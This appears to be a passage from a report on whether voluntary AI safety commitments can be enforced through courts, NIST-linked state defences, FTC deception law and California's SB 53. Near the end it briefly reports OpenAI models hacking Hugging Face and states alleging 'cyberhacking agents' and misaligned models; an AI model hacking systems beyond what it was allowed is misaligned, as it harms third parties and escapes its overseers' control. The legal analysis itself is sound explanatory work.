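In May 2021 the Hague District Court used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, among other sources, to interpret the unwritten standard of care that Shell owed under Dutch law. The judges thought the principles had such wide international support that it didn't matter whether Shell had committed itself to them. They ordered Shell to cut the net carbon emissions from its business and its products to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030.

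The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, and it too drew on soft law. But it found too little agreement among scientists and official bodies on the percentage by which a company like Shell must cut its emissions. It also doubted that making Shell sell less fuel would reduce total emissions, since other companies could sell the fuel instead. The court found that Shell was already on course to meet its targets for emissions from its own operations. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

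A Dutch claimant could try the same argument against an AI company, using safety guidance instead of the UN principles. The British guidance would be a weaker source because one government published it and expressly declined to make it a requirement. The claimant would also face the Court of Appeal's objection about numbers, since the guidance gives no figure for risk thresholds. A judge might accept that a developer needs a threshold but still be unable to say that the one it chose was too high.

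### Can a company defend itself by following NIST?

Guidance can also protect a company. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised risk management framework.

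Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained a similar defence. It was available to a company that discovered and fixed a violation itself and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent. But legislators postponed the act before it took effect and kept reconsidering its terms. The original wording shows how such a defence can work, but companies in Colorado may not be able to rely on it now.

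If a company scores low against NIST's framework, a state attorney general might use the rater's reasons to argue that the company had not substantially complied with it. A company with a high score might cite the score in its own favour. However, the defences based on compliance apply only to violations of the acts that contain them, so they wouldn't defeat a negligence claim by someone injured by a model.

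Because the Texas defence is tied to the "latest version" of NIST's guidance, NIST can change the conditions for the defence by revising that guidance, without a vote in the Texas legislature. NIST therefore partly sets the terms of a state law, even though it describes its guidance as voluntary.

### Broken promises and consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In general, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required them to have.

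The FTC has applied the same reasoning to a voluntary code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The agency also alleged that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry group's code of conduct. It could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case, whereas a first offence usually leads to an order to stop.

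The White House commitments would be harder to enforce this way. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments. Breaking a promise also isn't necessarily deceptive, since the company may have meant to keep it at the time. Later claiming to have kept it is riskier, because that is a statement of fact investigators can check. SB 53 makes enforcement easier in California, where a large developer's misleading statement about compliance with its own framework can be a violation even if no consumer relied on it.

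The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency began the inquiry in the summer and confirmed that it was looking for potential consumer protection violations. On 14 October it sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Twelve days later, Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands.

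The FTC has not announced that either company broke the law. Its interest in marketing materials suggests it may compare what the companies told the public with what they did. However, it has not publicly linked the inquiry to the White House pledges or any other voluntary text. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

States have gone further and sued. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported in October that at least eight states had accused OpenAI of violating their consumer protection laws. They allege, among other things, that it misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and is reviewing misaligned models. Florida's Attorney General, whose complaint relies partly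 on the state's law against deceptive practices, also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable.

California subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Courts have yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

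### Has anyone used a rater's score in court?

No court or regulator appears to have relied on a rater's score in any of these ways. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex comes closest, but the group compared one release with one company's framework and didn't use a score.

If raters come to matter in law, it will probably be by alerting authorities to gaps they might miss. An attorney general can read a framework without help, but may not notice that a company has skipped one of its own safeguards. A rater who checks every release for such gaps can point them out. The authorities would then rely on the company's documents and their own investigation.

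A score would be hard to use as evidence on its own. US federal judges ask whether an expert's method is reliable, and may consider how often it produces errors. A company's lawyers could point out that the two scorers of the White House pledges initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the items. The published reason for the score on a single item would be more useful to a court than the total.

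### A firmer yardstick, or fewer promises?

Raters benefit when voluntary practices become law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved whenever they release a new frontier model. Wang and colleagues often could not tell whether a company had not done something or just hadn't reported it. A compulsory report would resolve some of those cases. Raters can also call a missing report a breach of the law, which is harder to dismiss than a breach of "best practice".

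But California's law gives raters a firmer standard for disclosure than for safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what the companies claim. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so raters still have to decide whether a company's threshold is good enough. Part of the statute is itself non-binding, since developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Companies may also redact trade secrets, and the incident reports they send to the state are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 California will publish annual summaries of those incidents without naming companies, so raters can't use them to compare companies.

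The argument against hardening is that companies will promise less once they can be punished for breaking a promise. Under SB 53, a company that writes "we will" risks a penalty if it doesn't follow through, which gives it a reason to write "we may consider" instead. SaferAI gives lower marks for that kind of wording, even though a cautious lawyer might prefer it. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows why a lawyer might, because the "ambiguous" wording gave OpenAI room to argue that it had complied.

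There is only a little evidence of this caution. Meta gave legal uncertainty as one of its reasons for refusing to sign the EU Code, although most of its leading American competitors signed at least part of it. By July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. They could have done so to reduce their legal risk, but competition, the reason Anthropic gave, would explain the timing equally well.

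The Californian penalty may also be too small to change much. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the threshold for counting as large. An EU fine for the same company could reach at least €15 million.

Some companies now want stricter rules. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

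SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework covering all ten subjects, but they can respond by cutting anything they used to publish beyond what it requires and making the rest vaguer. New York's requirement for a description "in detail" could limit the vagueness from January 2027, if the state is willing to reject a framework that mostly lists things a company "may" do.
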